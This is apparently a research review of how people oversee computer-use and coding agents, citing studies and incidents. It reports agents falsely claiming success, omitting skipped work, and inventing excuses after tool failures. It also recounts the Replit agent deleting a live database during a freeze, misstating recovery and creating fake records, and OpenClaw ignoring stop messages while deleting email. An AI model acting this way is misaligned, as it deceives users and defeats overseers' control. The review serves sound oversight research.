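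An agent's stated reason sometimes did not drive its action. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, an agent may invent an excuse for not giving the user a value. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a related fault in phone agents by having another model read the agent's reasoning and work out which action it implied. An agent might argue for pressing Back and then correctly press Confirm, which they call a reasoning gap. In an execution gap, the reasoning is sound but the action is wrong. Execution gaps were more common, and a sizeable number remained even in the largest models.

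An agent can claim success when it has failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an Amazon purchase. The test software sent back a forged success message, and the agent declared the run finished without checking the order's status.

None of these faults requires an intention to deceive. The forged message misled the Gemini agent, which then misled others. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that outdated screenshots can also cause such faults, because a statement that was true when the agent wrote it can be false by the time the agent clicks.

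A user watching the live view can see a finger move the wrong way, but may have to open the order page to discover that the agent falsely claimed success. The screen doesn't show why the agent took an action.

### Agents that carry on regardless

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether computer-use agents stop when they should. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks that run on OSWorld's virtual desktop. Thirty look harmless until the agent sees the context, such as a request to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Another 30 are ambiguous. In one, the user asks for a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts, and agents that guess from the names can delete every file. The last 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

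The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On average, they pursued the goal in 80.8% of tasks despite signs that they should not. The rate ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They completed the undesired action in 41.3% of tasks. The smaller models often tried and failed, which made them look safer than they were.

A model, o4-mini, judged the runs. On 48 runs by GPT-4.1, it agreed with three of the researchers 93.75% of the time. It flagged every run they had flagged, but they had cleared about one in eleven of the runs it flagged. If that error rate held for all nine models, the average would be nearer 73%. The researchers also refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so neither figure is an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

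The narration was probably accurate in many of these runs, so 80.8% is not a rate of misreporting either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the enormous partition was unsafe and unrealistic, wrote that it should proceed as requested, and proceeded. Anyone reading its narration would have known what it was about to do.

Shayegani and colleagues use the term "thought–action disconnect" for runs where the agent recognises a risk or proposes something safer, then takes the risky action anyway. In their main example, a user asks the agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets every account on the computer read and change them. The agent, running on o4-mini, wrote that this was insecure and that 700, which restricts access to the owner, was safer. It added that the command was the next step if the user still wanted to go ahead, then typed the command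 with 777 in the same response.

A user would reasonably read that text as a question and expect the agent to wait. The code printed for that step types the command without pressing Enter, so a quick user may have had one more step to object. The live view would have shown the command, but only a user who knew what 777 meant would have understood it.

Shayegani and colleagues do not count how often this happens, but they observed it more clearly when they told agents to consider safety and context, or to reflect before each step. Those instructions reduced the average rate of pursuit to 65.2% and 61.4% respectively. But agents that went ahead anyway also wrote more careful-sounding text, which may reassure supervisors when they should intervene.

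### Plans, actions and final reports in 2026

Cai and colleagues measured how often a phone agent's next action matched the plan it had just stated. For their baseline, a small model with nine billion parameters, the two matched in 83.7% of the steps that could be checked with their rules. That leaves a mismatch in about one step in six, which is too many for someone following a ten-step task by text alone. Large commercial models may well do better.

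Training an agent to take correct actions does not necessarily make its actions match its plans more often. When Cai and colleagues trained the model to prefer the right action regardless of its plan, it completed one more of 116 test tasks than the baseline, but consistency fell to 80.0%. Their full method left correct plans alone and corrected only the actions that departed from them. With this method, consistency rose to 89.7% and task success rose from 60.3% to 69.0%.

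Final reports are less reliable than plans. Kumar and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 290 and failed 71, but claimed success in 64 of those failures. The other seven runs ended when the agent ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls.

The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. Its overall success rate was 80.3%, so a user who already knew that rate learned almost nothing from being told that a task was done.

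The text the agent wrote while working was more informative than its final report. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, with an average of 25.6 uses per failed run and 3.5 per successful run. Failed runs were also 2.4 times longer, which explains part of the difference. Someone who read this text as it appeared could have noticed doubts that the final report left out, but reading it would have taken time.

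The agent could also recognise impossible tasks when it checked for them in a separate step. Before each run, a read-only stage looked for evidence that the task was feasible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the others.

Some agents claim success less often than others but are no more accurate when they do. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested six text-based agents on deliberately altered websites. Four declared completion in nearly every run, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

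In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve newer models to review collections of documents or code, where it is easy to skip some of the work. They then checked the tool-call records to see whether the agents had opened every file. A single line unique to a file counted as opening it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The table shows five of the models, each with 100 runs.

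| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok 4.6 made few false claims, mostly because it didn't mention the files it had skipped. Such omissions may be harder for a supervisor to deal with than Claude Opus 5's explicit claims, which the supervisor can check.

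Each collection fit within every model's memory, so lack of room does not explain the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These were coding agents, and the rates may not apply to shopping or booking. However, Magentic-UI missed the tuna recipes because it did not scroll down, which suggests that browser agents have a similar weakness.

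Developers acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims," and the company concedes that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, 10.3% of the complaints concerned agents that misrepresented their own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating.

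A false report can also consist mostly of true statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the request the user cared about was still unfinished.

Simple changes to error messages and instructions may be part of the remedy. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, agents made up a value or an excuse in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They did so mainly when the software gave no sign that the tool had failed, and they reported the failure honestly when they received an error message. Adding a sentence that named a failure state to the instructions cut the dishonesty about tenfold. Websites are a harder case because a page can fail to save a change without showing an error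 message for the agent to report.

Benchmarks do little to discourage false claims. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failed run usually gets the same score whether or not the agent admits the failure.

### Replit: a false account of the damage

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze, and his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission," according to Tom's Hardware.

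When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted it but wrongly told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

The agent also created fake records. Huang (2026) says in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that it made four thousand of them to cover the damage. Huang's account is second-hand, and Fortune's report doesn't mention the records, so their purpose and timing are uncertain.

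Unlike most false reports, this one made things sound worse than they were. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that this was why it made the deletion. Nobody could check that from the conversation. The explanation is easy to accept because it resembles one a frightened employee would give, but it is only more text from the system that was wrong about the rollback.

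Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent could only plan. These measures limit what the agent can destroy even if its reports are false.

### OpenClaw: a stop message that did not stop it

The OpenClaw incident went wrong at a different point. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she later said had made her overconfident.

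The agent told Yue what it was about to do to her real inbox. *When AI agents misfire* (The Indian Express) describes screenshots showing the message "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15." Yue's messages, quoted in Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, escalated from "do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW," but the agent kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). By the time she ran to the computer and ended the processes, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

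Yue learned from the agent's narration what it intended to do, and she objected in time to save at least some of the mail. She needed a way to stop the agent that did not depend on it following her instructions, and a more accurate account would not have given her one.

OpenClaw may have had a stop command. Commenters told Yue that the software responds automatically to a message consisting only of "stop," according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. None of the messages quoted by Root.cz consisted of that word alone. If the commenters were right, Yue made a predictable mistake, because few people in an emergency will remember that the agent may ignore the message if they add another word. A visible button like the pause controls in other agents would avoid this problem, provided that it acts on the software running the agent.

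Yue blamed compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. She believed that this had removed her original instruction. But Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer without having retained anything. Its confession is therefore weak evidence about what happened, and so is its promise that it would not happen again.

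### Evidence the agent does not write

In both incidents, other records could have answered questions that the agents' statements left open. At Replit, a database log would have shown when the deletion happened and whether the fake records were created before or after it. A list of saved checkpoints would have cast doubt on the claim that recovery was impossible. For OpenClaw, a copy of the text the model received after compaction would have shown whether Yue's instruction was still there. The mail server's log could have shown how many emails the agent removed after each of her messages. None of these records would have prevented the deletions, but cutting off OpenClaw's access to the mailbox would have stopped it from deleting emails.

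Computer-use agents can provide similar evidence with little effort, because the software that carries out each click can record what it clicked. Comparing that record with the agent's text would expose a case in which the agent planned to tap a plus button but then issued a command to launch an app. It would not have exposed the failed Amazon return, because the log would contain the same forged success message that misled the agent. Someone had to look up the order itself to catch that error.

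Asking a second model to read the agent's account is less useful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that model judges treat confident closing messages as evidence of completion, but agents also write such messages when they wrongly claim success. On one set of app tasks, agents that explicitly signal completion wrongly claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that relies less on what the agent says. It tracks how the screen changes, how long steps take and how much text the agent produces, although one of its signals comes from the wording of the agent's reasoning. In the setting they highlight, it raised an alarm in 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful ones. In the failed runs, the alarm typically came 31 steps before the end. The monitor was weak at detecting failures that happened quickly and quietly.

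The amount of text the agent had produced by the end of a run predicted failure almost as well as all the signals combined. A product could therefore give users a rough warning just by flagging unusually long runs.

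## A comparison of four ways to divide work between user and agent

Users who can't rely on an agent's reports and don't have time to watch whole runs have to decide in advance how much work to hand over and when to check it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues, who also ran the dark-pattern experiment, compared four ways of doing this with 48 participants on live websites.

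Researchers had mostly studied oversight features in isolation, which made whole arrangements hard to compare. Chen and colleagues describe an arrangement by its delegation structure, which is how the user and the agent divide the work, and its engagement level, which is how involved the user stays while the agent works.

Existing products differ both in how users hand over a task and in whether users must keep watching. Users could delegate a whole task to Operator in watch mode, as they can to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, but only watch mode required them to stay engaged. With Magentic-UI, the user and the agent first agree on a plan, and the user can then watch or leave. Comparing watch mode with plan review therefore changes two things at once, so the result can't show which one mattered.

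### Preventing problems and correcting them

The study measures separately how often the agent took a problematic action and how often users corrected one once it was visible. The strategy affected the number of problematic actions more reliably than it affected users' ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in correction.

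Prevention can still greatly reduce errors, even if users get no better at correcting them. Suppose 40 of every 100 runs contain a problematic action and users correct half of them, leaving 20. If agreeing on a plan prevents half of the problematic actions and users still correct half of the rest, 10 remain. Without a plan, users would have to correct 75% of the problems to get the same result. In the earlier cost formula, the plan lowers *p*, the chance that a run goes wrong, but does not change *m*, the share of errors the user misses.

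Planning could lead to weaker gains in correction without making people careless. A plan probably prevents the errors that are easiest to foresee. If those are also the easiest to notice, the remaining errors are harder to notice than average. A strategy that prevents many problems also leaves fewer to correct, so its correction rate is hard to estimate from 48 people.

### A booking the plan did not cover

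Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flat in Lisbon for the nights of 9 and 10 May, at under $150 a night. The agent proposes to search for those dates, filter by price, choose the flat with the best reviews, fill in the booking form and ask before paying. The user adds that cancellation must be free. From then on, the agent ignores non-refundable flats, and the user doesn't have to watch for them.

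At checkout, the website shows that the flat is no longer free on 9 May and offers 10 and 11 May instead. The plan doesn't cover a change of dates. The agent accepts the new dates, because the plan is to book the flat with the best reviews, and starts filling in the form.

A user who looks up at this point sees the agent filling in a form, as they expected from the plan. To catch the error, they have to compare the small print on the page with their original request, not with the plan. They may not be looking at all, since approving a sensible plan is a good reason to do something else.

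The user could have told the agent to stop if the dates changed, but they would have had to foresee the problem. A general instruction to report any departure from the plan might not have helped, because the agent would have had to classify the new dates as a departure.

A different display might make the error easier to see. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends organising the record of a run around the user's "mandate," meaning their expectations of how the agent should do the task. The Lisbon booking appears to be making good progress in a list of planned steps, but the mistake would be visible if the display put the requested dates beside the selected ones.

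This fits the qualitative findings in Chen and colleagues. Whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether they recognised, during the run, that a risky moment called for their judgment. The Lisbon user has a pause button throughout, but an ordinary booking form gives no sign that they should press it.

Participants did not rate any one strategy best overall. Their ratings differed most clearly between contexts on trust, so people may not trust the same strategy equally in different settings. High trust would be weak evidence in a strategy's favor unless people trusted the agent more when it was right.

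### Planning with the agent did not improve people's trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involvement in planning helps people know when to trust an agent. Its 248 participants came from the recruitment platform Prolific. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and did six everyday tasks through simulated services rather than on a live screen. Three of its six initial plans had flaws.

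One group could edit the plans. Another could approve, correct or replace each action. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

He and colleagues counted trust as well placed when a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. The average was about 50% in every group, but accuracy depended on the plan. Between 75% and 97% of each group judged correctly when the initial plan was sound, compared with 3% to 27% when it was flawed. Most people were trusting nearly every plan rather than guessing. Anyone who trusted all six original plans would have scored exactly 50%, because half of them were sound.

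Involvement made people less confident and made the work more demanding, but neither change helped them tell good plans from bad ones. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The share of correct results shows where involvement could help:

| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
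| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Set and change alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights (sound plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan combined the two transactions in one step. Because the software turned each step into a single action, one transaction never happened. People who oversaw only the actions could replace an action but could not add a step, and all of them failed. Those who could edit the plan could easily fix this with a button for splitting a step, but only about one in nine got the right result.

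For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan didn't help, and overseeing the actions raised the success rate only from about 5% to about 22%.

In a 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call this the "goal-plan-execution gap." An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan and again when it turns the plan into actions. People could fix the currency plan only before the run and the Japanese itinerary only during it. Even in the 717 cases with a top-rated plan, the agent got about a third of the results wrong. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail, such as a value that did not match the request. Most of the others occurred because the old model failed to produce a valid action, which should be less common now.

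Some people also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% with no involvement and 75% among people who could edit only the plan. Across all six tasks, involvement made no significant difference to the share of correct results. These findings are less favourable to planning than those of the four-strategy comparison, but the experiments differ too much for either to refute the other. He and colleagues used an older agent, deliberately included flawed plans and required people to write steps in a strict format.

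### Is reading a plan a good substitute for watching?

Reviewing a plan at least takes a limited amount of time. In the study by He and colleagues, the group that controlled both plans and actions was paid for an extra ten minutes, or about 100 seconds per task. That is too long for setting an alarm but reasonable for arranging a week in Japan. It is also much less than the 12 minutes of watching in the Operator example, although simulated services involve little waiting.

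Before a run, people also do more than approve a plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent. They also monitored the agent and reviewed its work.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a theoretical case for shifting effort in this direction. It draws on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. When the system is highly automated, more of the supervisor's useful work is planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards. The Lisbon user, for example, would tell the agent next time to ask before changing the dates. Because such lessons apply to later tasks, plan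 review is more promising for errands people repeat than for a trip they take once.

A participant in the plan-then-execute study wanted something similar within a single task: plan, test, observe and then plan again. The study suggests that the agent first do a simulated run, so that the user can judge the plan and its results together. This would have exposed the missing currency transaction. On a live website, the simulated run would have to stop before payment, and the flat might no longer be available by the time the user approved it.

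### What people wanted from an agent played by a researcher

Cheng and colleagues ran a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 20 employees of a large technology company typed requests to what they believed was a browser agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. About half booked holiday rentals and the others shopped online.

This arrangement let the researcher make mistakes on purpose. In one task the "agent" got stuck in a loop because the requested option was unavailable, and in another it selected the wrong option and carried on. The study also included an ambiguous request, a purchase and a task that involved contacting someone.

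Participants wanted the agent to ask before it did anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they could not cancel. They also wanted it to ask before starting a voice call with customer service, which one person found "a bit scary." Another objected to an agent turning on the microphone without separate permission. Familiarity also mattered. One participant would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though little was at stake.

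The users had little patience for routine reports. One did not want to be told that "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it." Another wanted to hear nothing until the final click, with the login and payment details already filled in. People who planned to work on something else preferred a short summary at the end.

Participants disagreed about whether the agent should guess when a request was ambiguous. One was happy for it to guess when the alternatives led to similar results, but not when they were completely different products. Another did not want any guesses while exploring a site, because they might never discover that the other product existed. This objection is sound, because a stop button doesn't help when the user doesn't know the agent has made a choice.

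Almost no participants expected to watch an agent closely in real life. One said that doing so "would not [be] saving a whole lot of time or energy." Many pressed the interrupt button during the session, particularly when the agent made a mistake or kept repeating the same steps, but they were sitting in front of it and commenting aloud. One participant called the button "definitely not enough" for someone who wasn't staring at the screen.

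Opinions on plans were also mixed. Some participants always wanted one, to check that the agent had understood them. Others wanted one only for long, unfamiliar or risky tasks, so that they could glance at it and leave. Participants agreed more on changes of plan. They wanted the agent to tell them, immediately or at the end, if it departed from what they had approved. For the Lisbon booking, telling the user at the end would be too late unless the new reservation was also easy to cancel.

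These are preferences, and people do not always prefer what would protect them. One participant expected users to stop worrying about small payments, such as pizza orders, after the agent had got the first few right. Automation complacency begins this way, although worrying less may be sensible when the payment is small.

### Who can find the moments that need a person

A person's attention is most valuable just before an irreversible step and when the agent has to make an important choice that neither the request nor the plan settles. Most other steps can go ahead without it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes steps that only read information, which may need no interruption, from steps that change something, which may need confirmation.

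Software can use rules to find many irreversible steps. Chen and colleagues argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that builders should assign a form of oversight to each of several kinds of action: financial transfers, deletions, the handling of credentials, permission changes and messages to other people. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls a stop at a known step a checkpoint and contrasts it with escalation, in which the agent decides that it needs a person. A checkpoint still works when the agent is confident and wrong.

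*When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research showing that an interruption helps only if the user engages with it rather than clicking out of habit. For the Lisbon booking, a prompt that just asked "Confirm payment?" would do little, while one that showed both the requested and the selected dates would give the user something to decide.

Choices that the plan doesn't cover are harder to identify with a rule. The user knows best which of them matter but may be away from the screen. The agent encounters every choice, and some products rely on it to ask when it needs help. Microsoft's documentation for its computer-using agents describes human supervision this way: the agent contacts a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information. This fails if the agent guesses instead of asking, as agents often do.

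A separate monitor does not depend on the agent giving an honest account of its work. Kumar and colleagues used their monitor's alarms to call in a more powerful model, which intervened in 38 runs and rescued 23 of 70 failures. This shows that some alarms came early enough to help, but because the rescuer was a model, it does not show that a person would have known what to do.

Evidence from the planning stage, before the agent acted, gave a score of 0.74 for separating runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too weak for users to rely on when deciding which plans to skip, but it could help them choose which to read more carefully.

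A monitor can also check an agent's actions against a plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that eliminated plan violations in 37 of 72 affected runs. How much this helps depends on the quality of the plan. The same paper notes that SAGE, a different system for steering coding agents, may generate an incorrect plan and send the agent after a problem that does not exist. Checking the Lisbon booking against the original plan would have a related weakness, because that plan did not cover a change of dates. It would be better to check the page against the user's request.

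The best division is probably to let fixed rules catch irreversible steps and let a monitor check details the user has stated, such as dates and prices. Only the agent's questions can reveal a preference the user has not stated, so builders should still train agents to ask. Users contribute most by stating their limits before the run and answering a few specific questions during it.

Sometimes the mistake is in the request. In He and colleagues' flight task, the user has an important meeting "next Wednesday" but asks to fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. These dates conflict unless the user is writing on a Tuesday, and a good travel agent would have asked about them. But a plan that followed the instructions counted as perfect, and a monitor that compared the booking with the request would approve it.

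## Coding agents: hidden defects and routine approvals

The user of a coding agent describes a software feature, and the agent edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Supervising one differs from watching a browser agent because the user mostly reads code that stays still, but the data on it are better. Researchers have tracked programmers' eye movements as they checked an agent's work, and Anthropic has published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week on it, so those figures cover routine supervision that a one-hour experiment can't capture.

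### Code that passed its checks but was wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent produced correct code. In another two, its code had a silent defect, an error that causes no failed test or warning. In the remaining two, the automated checks failed and a comment explained why. Participants could read, edit and run the code or question the agent. They could finish a task only once the checks passed, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

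Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They had little trouble spotting the visible failures, which were hard to miss because the failed checks kept participants from finishing and the comment named the fault.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In one task, the code merged two classes when the second began just as the first ended, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. In a billing task, 9 of 12 fixed the defect.

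| What happened with the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In another five, the proof was visible, but the participant did not understand what it meant.

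The billing task shows why generic checks help so little. The function had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled payments, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and testing a cancelled payment would not. To find the defect, a participant had to test a refund, for example by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member, and notice that the total was $50 instead of zero.

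One participant, P29, understood the expected output but not all of the code. P29 ran the test cases and the compulsory check, and when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct." Dissanayake and colleagues don't connect this account to a particular task. On the billing task, the compulsory check would have passed, and the test cases would have helped only if one of them contained a refund. Another participant, P26, asked what the supplied example left out, then tried a missing case, the same word in capitals and in lower case, and the code failed.

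### Feeling watchful, acting watchful and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well participants thought they had checked the code, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect. These three measures often did not match.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether their solutions were correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the task that only one person solved, compared with 4.50 on the billing task. People checking Magentic-UI's answers with the new display were similarly confident when they were wrong.

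Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A coding tool could ask users how carefully they had checked, but interpreting a rating of 4 would require several ratings from the same user.

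Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether participants would fix a defect. They did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, and neither their typing speed nor how far they moved the cursor distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. But they paused more when they fixed the defect, perhaps to read and think. The keyboard was idle for 62% of the time, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of that extra time must have come after they found the defect, when they had to repair it and test the repair.

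Participants also wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that measured their heartbeat and breathing. Across all the silent-defect tasks, their eyes settled on a new point about 147 times a minute when they fixed the defect, compared with 167 when they didn't. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven a minute higher on the task they got right. A product that used the overall pattern to detect inattention would therefore have misjudged many of these people. The gaze measures also don't show whether participants looked at the faulty line.

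The watch readings did not differ reliably between correct and faulty code, or between success and failure. Participants' physical arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because they were settling in. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

### How long a warning lasts

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then did three more, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. One participant, P42, had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions."

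The 28% figure is probably closer to what people do when nobody has warned them. The second round also kept the first round's order of correct code, silent defect and visible failure, so an observant participant could have guessed which task to distrust.

Overall, participants caught silent defects at about the same rate before and after a visible failure in the same round (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues found a difference only when they looked at how soon the defect followed the failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that failure briefly restores people's attention, and that one success is enough to relax it again.

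That would be important if it held up, but the group with the intervening task had only six people. The 9% is also far below the 39% for people who had not yet seen a failure in that round. If the warning had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The counts also don't match, because 40% of the 35 later tasks is 14 catches and the two groups total 13, a difference that matters with numbers this small.

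### The shortcuts that experienced developers take

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and Passi asked the 17 developers in their study how they supervise agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may mostly reflect practices at that company.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. Some kept a list of things the agent must never delete, or constantly updated a file of project instructions, while others used the default settings. They planned with the agent and broke the work into pieces small enough to test separately. When a plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem, one of them would write the crucial lines of code and let the agent do the rest.

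Almost none of the developers watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and Passi think this was because the tasks were small and quick. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

Most of the supervision took place afterwards, and its depth varied with the stakes. One developer read every line of code for systems that other people relied on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code. One needed quite a bit of time just to find out how to change a font size. Each correction also meant another review, in case the agent had altered something else.

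To cope with this, they took shortcuts. Some treated the plan as a proxy for what the agent did, and one reported looking at the plan and not caring what happened in between. This assumes that agents follow their plans, but the phone agents that Cai and colleagues tested sometimes did not.

Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct, but every silent defect in the experiment passed its checks. One developer argued, correctly, that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, but writing such tests is as hard as reviewing the code. Some developers also ask the agent to write the tests, so a misreading of the request can end up in both the code and the tests.

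Developers also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." The silent-defect experiment suggests that such a reading is unreliable, since beginners in Python fixed only 17% of the defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers.

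Dhanorkar and Passi defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since checking everything would take too long. This defence works for the prototype but is weaker for unfamiliar code, where developers rely on the agent because they can't judge the code themselves, and so can't tell when a shortcut has failed.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users approve requests by reflex.

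Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Suppose one request in 100 is for a command the user should refuse. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but lets through 97% of the bad ones.

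Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they do object when they have a reason to. But people often reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, whereas few have a preference about routine actions such as how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Showing carelessness requires counting how often people approve requests they should have refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a supposed coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

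Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since about five in six did so even near the beginning of a session.

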